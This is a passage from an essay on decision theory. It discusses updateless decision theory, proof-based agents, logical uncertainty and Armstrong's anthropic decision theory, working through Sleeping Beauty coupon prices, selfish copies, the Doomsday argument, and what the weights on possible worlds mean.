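The procedure leaves out the agent's location partly because $U$ assigns values to histories. A history of Lewis's library might record that the man at Stanford escaped and the man in the Widener stacks did not, but it doesn't record which of them is "me". This is how Dai kept indexicals out of the theory. To use the procedure, Lingens would have to decide how much to value each man's escape.

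We can move a chance event into the weights. If a world has weight $w$ and contains a random event with probability $r$, we can replace that world with two, one of weight $wr$ where the event happens and one of weight $w(1-r)$ where it doesn't. The value of every plan stays the same. The absent-minded driver's mixed plan can be made definite in the same way. Suppose he rolls a three-sided die at each exit, continues on 1 or 2, and leaves on 3. Each of the nine possible pairs of rolls has weight 1/9. He reaches the motel in four of them, gets home in two, and takes the first exit in three, so the plan is worth (4 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 0)/9 = 4/3, as before.

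In cousin_it's most general case, the world weights follow the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can generate. He doesn't regard this prior as part of UDT, which can use any weights. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly. A commenter on his post pointed out that people give the two worlds of counterfactual mugging equal weight only because they see no reason to expect one to have a higher prior than the other. On this view, the probability of 1/2 for a coin toss is partly a guess about a mathematical fact.

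### Agents that search for proofs

Some versions of UDT don't use the mathematical intuition. LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory* describes one that uses first-order logic (a standard formal language for proofs) instead. In the simplest design, the agent has the source code of a world program that calculates utility. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I do $a$, the utility is $u$", then does the act with the highest proven utility.

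In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this agent can prove that taking one box yields \$1,000,000 and that taking both yields \$1,000. It needs no probability that the predictor is right. For the coupon bet, the world program can return half of what Beauty gets on heads plus half of what she gets on tails. At a price of 0.60, the agent can prove that buying yields 0.10 and refusing yields 0. The world weights remain as constants in the definition of utility. This may explain a disagreement in the comments on cousin_it's post, where he mentioned the priors used in small problems and Nesov replied that there were none, only a definition of utility.

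A well-known problem with proof search is that, in logic, "if I do $a$, the utility is $u$" is true for every $u$ if the agent doesn't do $a$. An agent that proved too early that it would refuse the coupon could also prove that buying yields −1,000, and refuse for that reason. In one safeguard, known as "playing chicken with the universe", the agent first looks for a proof that it won't do some act, and does that act if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, no such proof can then exist within the search limit.

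The agent may also be unable to prove an exact utility for any act. In one of cousin_it's examples, act A pays \$5, act B pays \$10, and the agent gets an extra \$1 if anybody ever proves a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. B is obviously better. But proving from those axioms that B pays exactly \$10 would amount to proving that they are consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible from the axioms themselves unless they are inconsistent. Nesov answered that the agent should also accept less precise proofs. It can prove that A yields \$5 or \$6 and that B yields \$10 or \$11, which is enough to choose B.

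Another commenter then changed the payments so that the ranges overlap. A now pays \$5, plus \$6 if anybody ever proves that P ≠ NP, a computer science conjecture that most experts believe. B pays \$10, plus \$5 if anybody ever proves that P = NP. The agent can prove that A yields \$5 or \$11 and that B yields \$10 or \$15, but that isn't enough to choose between them. If it is sure that nobody will prove P = NP, A is better when the probability of a proof that P ≠ NP is above 5/6. It is hard to see how an agent could make this choice sensibly without something like a probability for a mathematical claim.

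Proof-based agents also have trouble trusting their successors. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of axioms can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent relying on such a system can't use it to endorse everything a successor with the same system would prove. Demski and his co-authors therefore use probabilistic versions of updateless agents to study their persistence.

### Probabilities for mathematics

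In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the agent's payoff in one world depends on the output of a function representing Omega's prediction. The agent has to inspect this function and estimate how its output would vary with the output of S. Let $r$ be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and $s$ the probability if S refuses. Paying costs ½ × \$100 and gains ½ × ($r - s$) × \$10,000 in expectation, so paying is better if $r - s$ is above 1%.

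If the agent can prove what the function returns in each case, these probabilities are 1 and 0. Otherwise it needs a way to estimate them. The best-known proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It treats each statement's probability as a market price between 0 and 1, and keeps adjusting the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of pi have no efficiently detectable pattern, the prices for a digit too distant to calculate will settle at about 1/10 for each possible value.

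These prices change as the algorithm proves more statements. A designer using them in an updateless procedure would have to choose which day's prices to use, and that choice can determine what the agent does.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin and asks you for the \$100 after telling you that the digit is odd.

A coin flip requires two world programs, each with weight 1/2. For a digit of pi, one world program is enough, and it calculates the digit. The 1/2 then has to come from $M$, which assigns equal probability to two histories even though one of them is mathematically impossible.

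If the agent uses the $M$ it had before anyone worked out the digit, a plan to pay is worth \$4,950, as it was with the coin. If it works out the digit first and then uses an $M$ that reflects the result, paying just loses \$100. McAllister's formulas allow either, because they require $M$ to be a probability distribution for each plan but don't specify how much calculation goes into it.

Some people who would pay in the coin version don't want to pay here. In the comments on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one reader would pay after a coin toss but leans towards never paying over a digit of pi, because a different digit would be inconsistent with other things we know. Another reader considered an agent that would have worked out the digit after 1,000 days if Omega hadn't appeared. Perhaps it should accept the deal until that day and refuse afterwards.

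### How much mathematics to treat as unknown

Calculating everything first can also leave the agent with less money. In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent faces Newcomb's boxes but has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it must reason about the agent's design. In a 2023 reply to comments on cousin_it's post, Dai described how this reasoning might go. UDT1.1 isn't updateless about logical facts. An agent that uses it will simulate the predictor, learn its prediction, and then take both boxes, because that pays \$1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets \$1,000.

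Nesov had objected that a predictor like this might as well be a rock, because its forecast doesn't depend on what the agent decides. The agent, he argued, loses only because of how the problem is set up. Dai answered that the predictor reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent, particularly the fact that the agent will update on the forecast.

A bargaining game has the same structure. Two players each write down a demand, and each gets what they demanded unless the total is more than \$10, in which case both get nothing. A person playing against a superintelligence can demand \$9, knowing that it will predict this and demand only \$1.

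An obvious suggestion is that the agent should choose not to simulate its opponent. cousin_it replied that the challenge was to find a general theory from which this choice would follow, and that the existing formal versions of UDT did not address when an agent should stop thinking. Dai calls it "seemingly obvious" that the agent should also be updateless about logic, but considers it an open problem how to do this without causing other difficulties.

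An updateless agent that plans from early mathematical beliefs can still calculate. In another example from the comments on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one of two envelopes contains \$100, and opening the other loses \$10,000. A long calculation would reveal which is which. If the agent has time, it will plan to do the calculation and use the result like any other input to choose which envelope to open. If it doesn't have time, it will leave both closed, because opening one at random loses \$4,950 on average.

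A problem arises when the payoff under one mathematical possibility depends on what the agent would do under another. Suppose an agent assigned a 1% probability to 123 + 456 = 600 before it had learned to add properly. Omega now tells it that the sum is 579 and asks for \$100. If the sum had been 600, Omega would have given the agent \$20,000, provided the agent would have paid after hearing 579. Under the agent's early beliefs, the plan to pay has an expected value of 0.01 × \$20,000 − 0.99 × \$100 = \$101. An agent that is updateless about arithmetic will therefore pay, although it now knows that it could never have won the prize.

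Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects to UDT because an agent that keeps acting on its old mathematical beliefs may follow a bad strategy forever just because it was once wrong about mathematics. He would not build a robot that way. Updateless decision theorists he talked to disagreed about how early the agent's prior should be, and he thinks the original view may have been as early as possible, even before the agent existed. But an agent that knows nothing about the universe seems badly equipped to judge plans for living in it.

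Wyeth suggests the agent should instead apply evidential decision theory to plans, using everything it knows when it adopts one, including the mathematics it has worked out. It would then do well in Newcomb-like problems it had foreseen. He admits this has some of the same problems, because an agent that can rewrite itself might start as soon as it is created, when it still knows almost nothing.

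### The cost of comparing plans

Even with all the probabilities settled, UDT1.1 is impractical for most problems. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor 2024), a series of posts about adapting UDT to limited computing power, considers an agent that makes a series of observations and can act after each. A plan assigns an act to every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are 31 sequences of fewer than five observations, and about 2.1 billion plans. For sequences of fewer than ten observations, there are about $10^{308}$ plans.

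The environment may also react to any part of the plan, so a full description of the environment has to give the probability of each next observation for every plan the agent could adopt. *UDT1.01* argues that an updateless agent therefore uses an enormous amount of information about the world, all of which somebody has put into the problem at the start without explaining its source. An updating agent gathers at least some of this information as it goes. This information was easy to overlook in the coupon bet because it fitted into a few lines of code.

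Diffractor doubts that anyone can do much better without assuming more about the environment. For any plan, some possible environment rewards an agent for following it exactly and punishes every deviation, so no shortcut works in every environment. Diffractor instead rules out most environments and looks for an algorithm that improves one choice at a time until it reaches a plan that is probably good, though not necessarily the best. This approach gives up some of the coordination that Dai's 2010 correction was meant to secure. The fifth post in the series covers logical induction, and the eighth presents an algorithm.

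### Dai's doubts

Dai (2023) wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track. UDT had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the puzzles about self-location. He hadn't expected the remaining problems to stay open for so long.

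Some of these problems concern $M$. When an agent is going to refuse, it isn't clear what it means to say that a certain history would have followed if its program had returned "pay". Researchers disagree about whether to treat this as an ordinary conditional probability or as a special kind of counterfactual, and Dai doubts that either definition has been shown to give reasonable decisions. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can read its own source code. Humans can't, so Dai doesn't know how they should reason about the logical connections between their own choices and other people's.

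One commenter, who was working on a different mathematical theory of agents, thought Dai was too pessimistic. The commenter believed that none of the old formal versions of UDT was right, but that later work had largely supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations. Dai replied that, in his experience, new problems tend to appear just when a philosophical solution seems close.

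Dai (2025) lists problems he has tried to make clearer to himself and others in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. The list still includes probability theory and decision theory, and it has a separate entry for the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty.

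## Deciding by preferences over copies instead of self-locating probabilities

To use an updateless procedure, Beauty must assign values to whole worlds, so she first has to decide how much a coupon is worth to her when a copy of her buys it. Armstrong built anthropic decision theory around that choice, publishing it in 2011 and revising it in 2017. He argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems because a credence in heads doesn't settle what Beauty should do. She must also decide whether she is responsible for her copies' choices, and a thirder and a halfer who disagree about that can buy the same coupons. He therefore doesn't choose between thirding and halfing, and looks for the right decision directly. In his view, people disagree about Sleeping Beauty partly because the problem doesn't specify what she cares about.

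### Three principles

Anthropic diachronic consistency requires that an agent never give up anything of value to change what a later version of itself will do, if both versions have the same knowledge and preferences. At a price of 0.60, a plan to buy coupons is worth 0.10 to a Beauty who wants to win as much as possible in total. If she were going to refuse on waking, she would pay up to 0.10 on Sunday to prevent it, which would violate the principle. The principle applies to conditional decisions, so the later version may still respond to new evidence. For example, Beauty can want on Sunday for her later self to do one thing after seeing heads and another after seeing tails.

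In the incubator case, no Beauty exists beforehand to make a plan. Armstrong deals with this through the principle of irrelevant outside details, under which background facts shouldn't affect the agents' choices if they don't change what the agents can do or what would result. One such fact is whether the machine copied an earlier Beauty or made the new ones from scratch. Armstrong thinks a Beauty in her room shouldn't pay to find out, because the answer couldn't help her decide. The new Beauties should therefore follow the plan that an earlier Beauty would have made. His 2011 version also has them decide as if a single agent controlled them all, and he acknowledges that some people may find this kind of assumption too strong.

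The principle of irrelevant inside details is that two problems call for the same decisions if they have the same worlds with the same probabilities, the same number of agents facing the same choices, and the same value for each agent in every outcome that could occur. Identical Beauties can't make different choices, so an outcome where one buys and the other refuses doesn't count. A follower of CDT might object that this assumes EDT. Armstrong replies that even a follower of CDT would want other people and her own future copies to behave this way. He needs the principle only for copies that are selfish towards each other, and he suggests they could see it as a deal that benefits them all.

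These principles depend on a view about updating. DiGiovanni thinks agents should update unless they have made a commitment, so he would say that a waking Beauty need not follow a plan just because she would have liked it on Sunday.

### What the coupon is worth to different Beauties

Suppose Beauty serves an impersonal cause. Armstrong's examples are hugging sick orphans and drowning kittens. All her winnings go to the cause, whichever awakening they come from, so buying at price $x$ is worth $1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$, the same as for a Beauty who wants the most money in total, and she should pay up to 2/3. The same is true if she values the welfare of each copy and adds it up. She can be selfish towards everyone else, as long as she doesn't mind which copy gets the money. (If she cares about everyone, she will also care about the person selling the coupons, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine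 sell them.)

If she instead cares about how well her copies do on average, two gains of $1-x$ count as a single gain of $1-x$. Buying is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - x,$$

so she should pay at most 1/2. It may seem odd for one woman to average over two of her own days. Armstrong imagines a Beauty who takes her winnings as chocolate and eats it at once. She wakes for good a week after the experiment, and because of the potion she remembers eating chocolate on only one day, even if the coin landed tails. If what she values is the memory of pleasure, averaging makes sense.

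### Two ways to be selfish

In 2011, Armstrong argued that selfish copies should also pay at most 1/2. A selfish Beauty who buys gains $1-x$ on tails, however many other Beauties there are, and a Beauty who values the average gain across copies also counts a gain of $1-x$. The two should therefore make the same choice, by the principle of irrelevant inside details.

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (Beluga, 2014) argues for 2/3 instead. In its version, a gnome sits in each of two cells before the incubator tosses its coin. Heads puts a human in one cell and tails puts one in both, and a gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its cell. Neither gnome knows which cell it is in, so each considers four equally likely combinations of cell and coin result. A human appears in the gnome's cell in three of them, and the coin landed tails in two of those three. After seeing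 a human, the gnome should therefore have credence 2/3 in tails and advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. This is ordinary updating because the gnome existed all along, but the argument requires two gnomes to exist however the coin lands. If gnomes appeared only alongside humans, they would face the same puzzle as the humans.

The gnome's method goes wrong for humans who aren't selfish. If a human adds up everyone's winnings, the gnome recommends paying up to 4/5, as a thirder who follows EDT would, instead of 2/3. If a human averages the winnings, it recommends 2/3 instead of 1/2. These prices are too high because the gnome has ruled out the case where its own cell is empty and the other human loses money on heads, as happened with the green rooms. One commenter on Beluga's post pointed out that the gnome's prices are right for someone who cares about other people's money only in worlds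 where she exists.

Armstrong's 2017 version includes both answers by distinguishing two kinds of selfishness. He calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, and it could be either. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so a world with only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish one also ignores Snow White on tails, when both exist, but on heads she values whichever of them exists, because that person has exactly her psychology. His table gives the value to Sleeping Beauty of buying the coupon at price $x$. The probabilities and the last two rows follow from his figures.

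| World | Probability | Adds up welfare | Averages welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | $2-2x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Expected value | | $1-\tfrac{3}{2}x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}-x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{3}{4}x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}-x$ |
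| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish Beauty has half as much at stake as the one who adds up welfare, but both will pay up to the same price. The difference in stakes matters if an agent has mixed motives. A Beauty who gives equal weight to adding and averaging will pay up to 0.60, while one who gives equal weight to physical selfishness and averaging will pay up to about 0.57.

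A Beauty could also want her copy to lose as strongly as she wants to win. On tails her gain and her copy's gain cancel, and on heads she loses $x$, so she won't buy at any positive price. As Armstrong notes, psychological selfishness is an even mixture of this attitude and adding up both copies' welfare, so its price is between 0 and 2/3.

The psychologically selfish price of 1/2 seems harder to defend if the women can learn their names. Suppose the coupon costs 0.60 and a note tells Sleeping Beauty who she is. She can now rule out the world with only Snow White in it. The remaining worlds contribute ¼ × (−0.60) + ½ × 0.40 = 0.05 to the value of buying, so she wants the coupon. Snow White would want it too after reading her own name. But because the coupon costs more than 1/2, each of them would refuse it before reading the note, despite knowing that she will want it whatever the note says.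 Sleeping Beauty could still refuse afterwards if she thought her choice was linked to Snow White's, because a rule under which both buy is worth 1/2 − 0.60 = −0.10 to her. She would then be giving up the coupon for the sake of a world in which she doesn't exist, and it is questionable whether that is still selfish.

### Whom to include in the average

Under halfing, Beauty reasons as if she were a random member of a group of observers, called her reference class. So far that class has contained only the people in the experiment, but it could also include everyone else in the world. Changing the class can change her credence in tails, and it is hard to find a principled way to choose it.

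Armstrong finds the same effect in averaging. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of her copies and $\Omega$ other people. If she buys the coupon, the average falls by $x/(1+\Omega)$ on heads and rises by $2(1-x)/(2+\Omega)$ on tails. The highest price she should pay makes these equal:

$$\frac{2(1-x)}{2+\Omega} = \frac{x}{1+\Omega}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega}.$$

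The price is 1/2 with no outsiders, about 0.57 with one, 0.65 with ten and 0.664 with a hundred, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows. When there are many outsiders, one more copy hardly changes the size of the population, so averaging gives nearly the same price as adding.

A halfer whose reference class contains the same $\Omega$ outsiders has a credence in tails equal to this price. The chance that a random member of the class is in the experiment is $1/(1+\Omega)$ on heads and $2/(2+\Omega)$ on tails. The coin is fair, so her credence in tails is the second chance divided by the sum of the two. In choosing the reference class, a halfer decides which facts about strangers are evidence about a coin toss, whereas Armstrong's Beauty decides which strangers she cares about. It is still odd that the price of a coupon should depend on how many people live far away, but this kind of difficulty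 is familiar from moral theories based on average welfare.

### Copies that are not identical

The three principles apply to identical agents, who know that they will make the same choices. To extend the theory to agents that are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

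He illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If the players believe they will make the same choice, both cooperate, and the belief is true. If they believe they will make opposite choices, each defects, hoping that the other cooperates, and the belief is false. An agent following anthropic decision theory looks for self-confirming linkings and accepts one with any agent that would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

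In Armstrong's example, two Beauties serve the same impersonal cause. Each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, in which case she would pay 5 pence extra for it. They can safely assume that they will choose alike if the price is below 2/3 of a pound or more than 5 pence above that. At 69 pence, a Beauty who assumed this would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she didn't, so the assumption could be false. If they drop it, each counts only her own coupon and both refuse. They then choose alike, but only because neither assumed they would.

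Several linkings can be self-confirming at once, and agents may disagree about which is best. CDT amounts to accepting one in which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent. When other linkings would benefit both agents but divide the gains differently, the agents have to bargain. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide these gains, and he doesn't supply one.

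### The Presumptuous Philosopher and Doomsday

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to thirding. In this thought experiment, physics allows the universe to have either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and gives no reason to favour either. Physicists are about to do an experiment to find out which is correct. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because thirding makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more likely. He will bet at those odds, and keep doing so even after strong evidence for the smaller universe.

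Armstrong notes that the number of philosophers matters as well as the number of observers. If each universe contains just one such philosopher, thirding gives him even odds, because there is one location like his in each. The paradox arises only if the larger universe has something like a trillion trillion such philosophers for each one in the smaller. If the philosopher adds up everyone's welfare, Armstrong thinks he should accept the extreme odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion others will make the same bet and win too. If he is selfish, he counts only his own winnings and bets at even odds. When a universe contains both kinds of philosopher, the altruists don't count what the selfish ones win, because assuming that both kinds will choose alike would not lead them to do so.

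According to Armstrong's table, this solution works only for psychologically selfish philosophers. A physically selfish philosopher ignores universes without him, and any particular philosopher is far more likely to exist in the larger universe, so he will bet on it at a trillion trillion to one for his own benefit alone. Beluga accepts that selfish agents should bet this way and doesn't consider this a strong objection. Armstrong could answer that a philosopher with those preferences ignores almost all the cases in which the bet loses, though many people would probably still find the bet absurd.

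The Doomsday argument is a problem for halfing. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, and that either 200 billion or 200 trillion will ever live. A random human has a 1/2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, and a 1/2,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. Under halfing, an early place in history is therefore strong evidence for early extinction. Thirding cancels this effect by favouring the larger population by the same factor of 1,000.

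Armstrong turns the argument into a choice between two coupons. Event X has probability $p$ and ensures humanity's survival, so that $N$ people will live in total instead of $n$. Event Y also has probability $p$ but is independent of X. Each coupon pays £1 if its event happens. To someone who cares about average welfare, the coupons are worth

$$V_X = \frac{p}{N}, \qquad V_Y = p\left(\frac{p}{N} + \frac{1-p}{n}\right).$$

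With $p = 1/2$ and $N$ a thousand times $n$, the coupon for Y is worth about 500 times as much as the coupon for X. The buyer gives X and Y the same probability, but she prefers the coupon for Y because £1 raises average welfare more when fewer people ever live. An observer might mistake this preference for a belief that humanity will die out. Someone who cares about total welfare would value the two coupons equally.

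### Whether the disputed number has moved into the values

Armstrong's theory removes the probability of being in one location rather than another, but it still depends on the probabilities of worlds. If the coin had a 90% chance of landing tails, a Beauty who adds up welfare would pay up to 0.95 for the coupon.

A critic could say that he has only given it another name. If $n$ copies in a world of probability $P$ receive payoffs $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, averaging gives the world a value of

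$$P \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i = \sum_i \frac{P}{n}\,u_i.$$

Each copy's payoff thus has a weight of $P/n$. In Beauty's case, the weights are 1/2 for the heads awakening and 1/4 for each tails awakening, the same numbers that a halfer uses as credences. Adding the copies' payoffs instead of averaging them gives every awakening a weight of 1/2, which becomes the thirder's 1/3 when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Dai raised a similar doubt in his 2023 list of open problems, where he wrote that treating approaches to anthropic reasoning as preferences "seems to sidestep the problem" and asked where those preferences were supposed to come from.

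One reply is that we have other sources of evidence about values. People argue for and against average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize average welfare, without thinking about amnesia or coins. Beauty may also know that she shares a bank account with her Tuesday self, which gives her a reason to add up the winnings whatever she believes about her location. The correspondence between caring about averages and halfing is also inexact, since a halfer who follows EDT and wants the most money in total pays up to 2/3 without caring about averages. But this reply gives little help to someone with no settled attitude to copies. She might try to form one by asking how likely she is to be in the tails world, which is the question she was supposed to avoid.

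Armstrong's theory also doesn't determine what Beauty should expect on waking. Suppose that on tails an alarm will go off a few minutes after each awakening, and on heads it won't. She may wonder how likely the alarm is. She can use the theory to decide whether to put in earplugs, because that choice has the same structure as the coupon. If the alarm is as bad as losing 1 and the earplugs are as bad as losing $x$, she should wear them if $x$ is below 2/3 or 1/2, depending on whom she cares about. Beluga suggests that the most sensible way to turn the question about probability into a decision is to ask how a selfish agent should bet. But Armstrong found two ways to be selfish, so this doesn't give Beauty a single number. He could say that no question remains once she has decided about the earplugs. A thirder or a halfer would answer that she can still be more or less surprised by the alarm.

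### Whether selfish preferences last

Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept. Even a selfish agent has to value its near-future self, since otherwise it would hardly be making decisions, but ordinary life doesn't settle which future or possible people count as that self. He would infer a useful concept of identity from what an agent cares about, whereas people usually decide who they are first and then care about that person. He also thinks that selfish agents able to change their definition of selfishness will have a motive to do so.

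*Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011) describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist regards both copies as its future selves, so it wants the chooser to pick the 2 units for the other copy. But if the chooser is an egoist of the same kind, it will take the 1 unit for itself. The original would therefore prefer to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

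Dai compares three designs for a selfish agent. The first values only its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. The second values what happens in the world, and its values include a detailed description of itself from the start. The third starts out caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. The first and third would want to change themselves because they refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The second is stable, but humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves. A commenter replied that the brain doesn't need a description if it can point to the person it belongs to, much as a file path refers to the disk of the computer it's stored on. This works for everyday selfishness, but after someone is copied, the pointer refers to a different person in each copy, which caused the problem for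 Dai's egoist.

An agent of the third kind could freeze its present values and so become the second kind. Humans might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and try to undo the change. Dai points out that someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish.

In his 2023 list, he says that updateless decision theory avoids this instability only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, whereas humans seem to have them. Anyone about to be copied does better in expectation if the copies will care about each other equally, so one could argue that humans should change their values, and that a copy that looks after only itself is abandoning a sensible plan. But a copy that already exists, never agreed to such a plan and wants the 1 unit for itself gains nothing by giving that unit up. Impersonal values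 don't guarantee stability either. An agent that updates on evidence and whose goal is to help orphans would still want to bind itself in advance to pay in counterfactual mugging.

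## What the weights on possible worlds mean

Armstrong's Beauty decides how much she cares about each copy, but she still gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each. An updateless agent keeps such weights even after it has seen how the coin landed. Ordinary beliefs about the coin would change at that point, so it isn't obvious what the weights stand for. Dai took up the question in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* in December 2009, a few months after he published his algorithm. He described four readings that he had considered or held and found a problem with each.

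### Dai's four readings

On the usual reading, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai thought it arbitrary that one world should be real and the others not. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would also be very lucky that the real one does. Nobody knows anything about what makes a world real, so an agent has no basis for the weights it starts with.

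Suppose instead that every possible world is real, and that the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. Before it has observed anything, the agent seems to have no reason to favor one world over another. But it can't always give every world the same weight. If there is one world for each whole number, equal weights add up to zero or infinity instead of 1. One reader suggested integrating over the worlds. Another pointed out that a uniform distribution over a line can become uneven when the points are relabeled, so one would first have to choose how to measure the distance between worlds.

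Reality might also come in degrees, with each world's weight measuring how real it is. People sometimes call this quantity "reality fluid". Dai found it just as arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others. An agent that has observed nothing also can't know how real each world is.

On the remaining reading, all possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. A weight of 1/2 on heads then means that the agent cares equally about what happens after heads and after tails. These weights, also called a caring measure, are arbitrary too, but Dai thought this might matter less because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admitted that this reading might only add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

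Dai leaned towards the caring reading because it makes arbitrary weights least problematic. An agent's starting weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. Evolution may have supplied that information by building useful expectations into our genes, but Dai answered that we can trust those expectations only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and then it needs a starting point of its own. The caring reading also suits updateless decision theory (UDT), since seeing a coin land gives an agent no obvious reason to change what it cares about.

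A reader asked how choosing one interpretation over another would change anyone's behavior. Dai replied that the interpretations suggest different ways of looking for the right prior. Someone who takes the weights to be beliefs will look for evidence or principles of rationality, while someone who takes them to be values will look to moral philosophy.

### Caring only about pleasant worlds

One reader concluded from the caring reading that if the weights are a matter of taste, so is the difference between a creationist and an atheist. The world that science describes can kill him, so he asked why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which puts all the weight on worlds where everything turns out as he wants.

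The reply was that this isn't the prior he actually has, because he also cares about worlds where things go badly. Suppose a \$1 lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning \$1,000,000. By ordinary weights, buying it loses 90 cents on average. Someone who cared only about the worlds where she wins should spend all her money on tickets. If a person wouldn't do that even after being convinced that every possible world is real, she must care about the versions of herself who would lose. She also has no reason to switch to weights that count only the winning worlds, because by her present weights she would then lose an average of 90 cents on every ticket she bought.

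The reader also argued that infinitely many worlds go well whatever he does, so he needn't bother with the difficult ones. But worlds that go well regardless can't favour one act over another. Let $w_e$ be the total weight of these easy worlds and $C$ the value of what happens in them. Let $w_h$ be the weight of the hard worlds, where act $a$ leads to a value of $u(a)$. The act is then worth

$$V(a) = w_e C + w_h\,u(a).$$

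However large $w_e$ is, the best act is the one with the highest $u(a)$, unless $w_h$ is zero, which would mean that he doesn't care about the hard worlds at all and can relax.

On the caring interpretation, the weight of a world is separate from the value of what happens in it. A woman who cares about living until tomorrow can give a large weight to worlds with a bus in them and a very low value to being hit by the bus. Another reader confused the two when calling this interpretation bizarre. The reader objected that such a woman doesn't give death a probability of zero, because if she did, she would step in front of buses.

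These replies show that the caring reading doesn't let people believe whatever they like, but not that someone with strange weights is making a mistake. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines a man who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi feels that this must be wrong in some important sense, but on the caring reading, the man may simply care an unusual amount about worlds with Bigfoot next door. Dai thought that arguments about what people should value are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

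### How observations can matter

One reader imagined an altruist who sees a coin land tails and goes on caring about the heads worlds. The reader argued that she would still be almost certain that the coin had landed tails in her own world, and asked what this certainty would be if probabilities measure care. The suggestion in the thread was that a probability also reflects how much she can influence a world. UDT treats care and influence separately. Without a predictor, nothing she does after seeing tails affects the heads worlds, so she can act as if she were certain of tails without caring any less about the heads worlds.

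The same reasoning covers gradual learning. Suppose half of an agent's weight is on worlds where a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and half is on worlds where it does so 10% of the time. The agent sees eight heads in ten flips. Its next bet matters only in worlds with exactly that record, and the two kinds of world contribute to these in the ratio

$$\frac{0.9^8 \times 0.1^2}{0.1^8 \times 0.9^2} = 9^6 = 531{,}441.$$

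The agent will therefore bet on heads at odds of almost nine to one, as it would have done by updating.

However, this works only because the starting weights already linked past flips to future ones. Another reader had noticed that his own coins came up heads about half the time, and asked whether such regularities would still mean anything on the caring reading. That depends on the weights. If an agent gives equal weight to every possible sequence of eleven flips, then after ten heads the two possible continuations still have equal weight, so the earlier flips are no guide to the next one. Suppose the agent instead gives equal weight to each possible *number* of heads, from 0 to 11, and divides that weight equally among the sequences with that number. Eleven heads in a row then has a weight of 1/12, and ten heads followed by tails has a weight of 1/132, so after ten heads the agent will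 bet on heads at odds of eleven to one.

So past frequencies guide an agent only if it already cares more about worlds where the future resembles the past. People who take the weights to be beliefs face a similar difficulty, the problem of induction. But they can say that one of the two agents expected the right thing. If every possible world is real, each continuation happens somewhere, and neither agent was wrong about what would happen.

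It is harder to explain why favouring simple worlds has worked so well so far. The reader who proposed wishful thinking used to say that he favoured simplicity because the real world is simple. He had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it had failed. The reply was that an algorithm that cares more about simple worlds might, from the inside, feel as if it believed the real world is simple. That may explain why he expects simplicity to keep working, but not why it has worked. If all possible worlds are real, some people remember their wishes coming true, and others remember orderly lives that are about to turn into chaos. He could say that such people are rare, but on the caring reading this only means that he cares little about them. A defender can insist that an orderly past needs no explanation, but this seems to me the least convincing part of the view.

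### The caring measure in quantum mechanics

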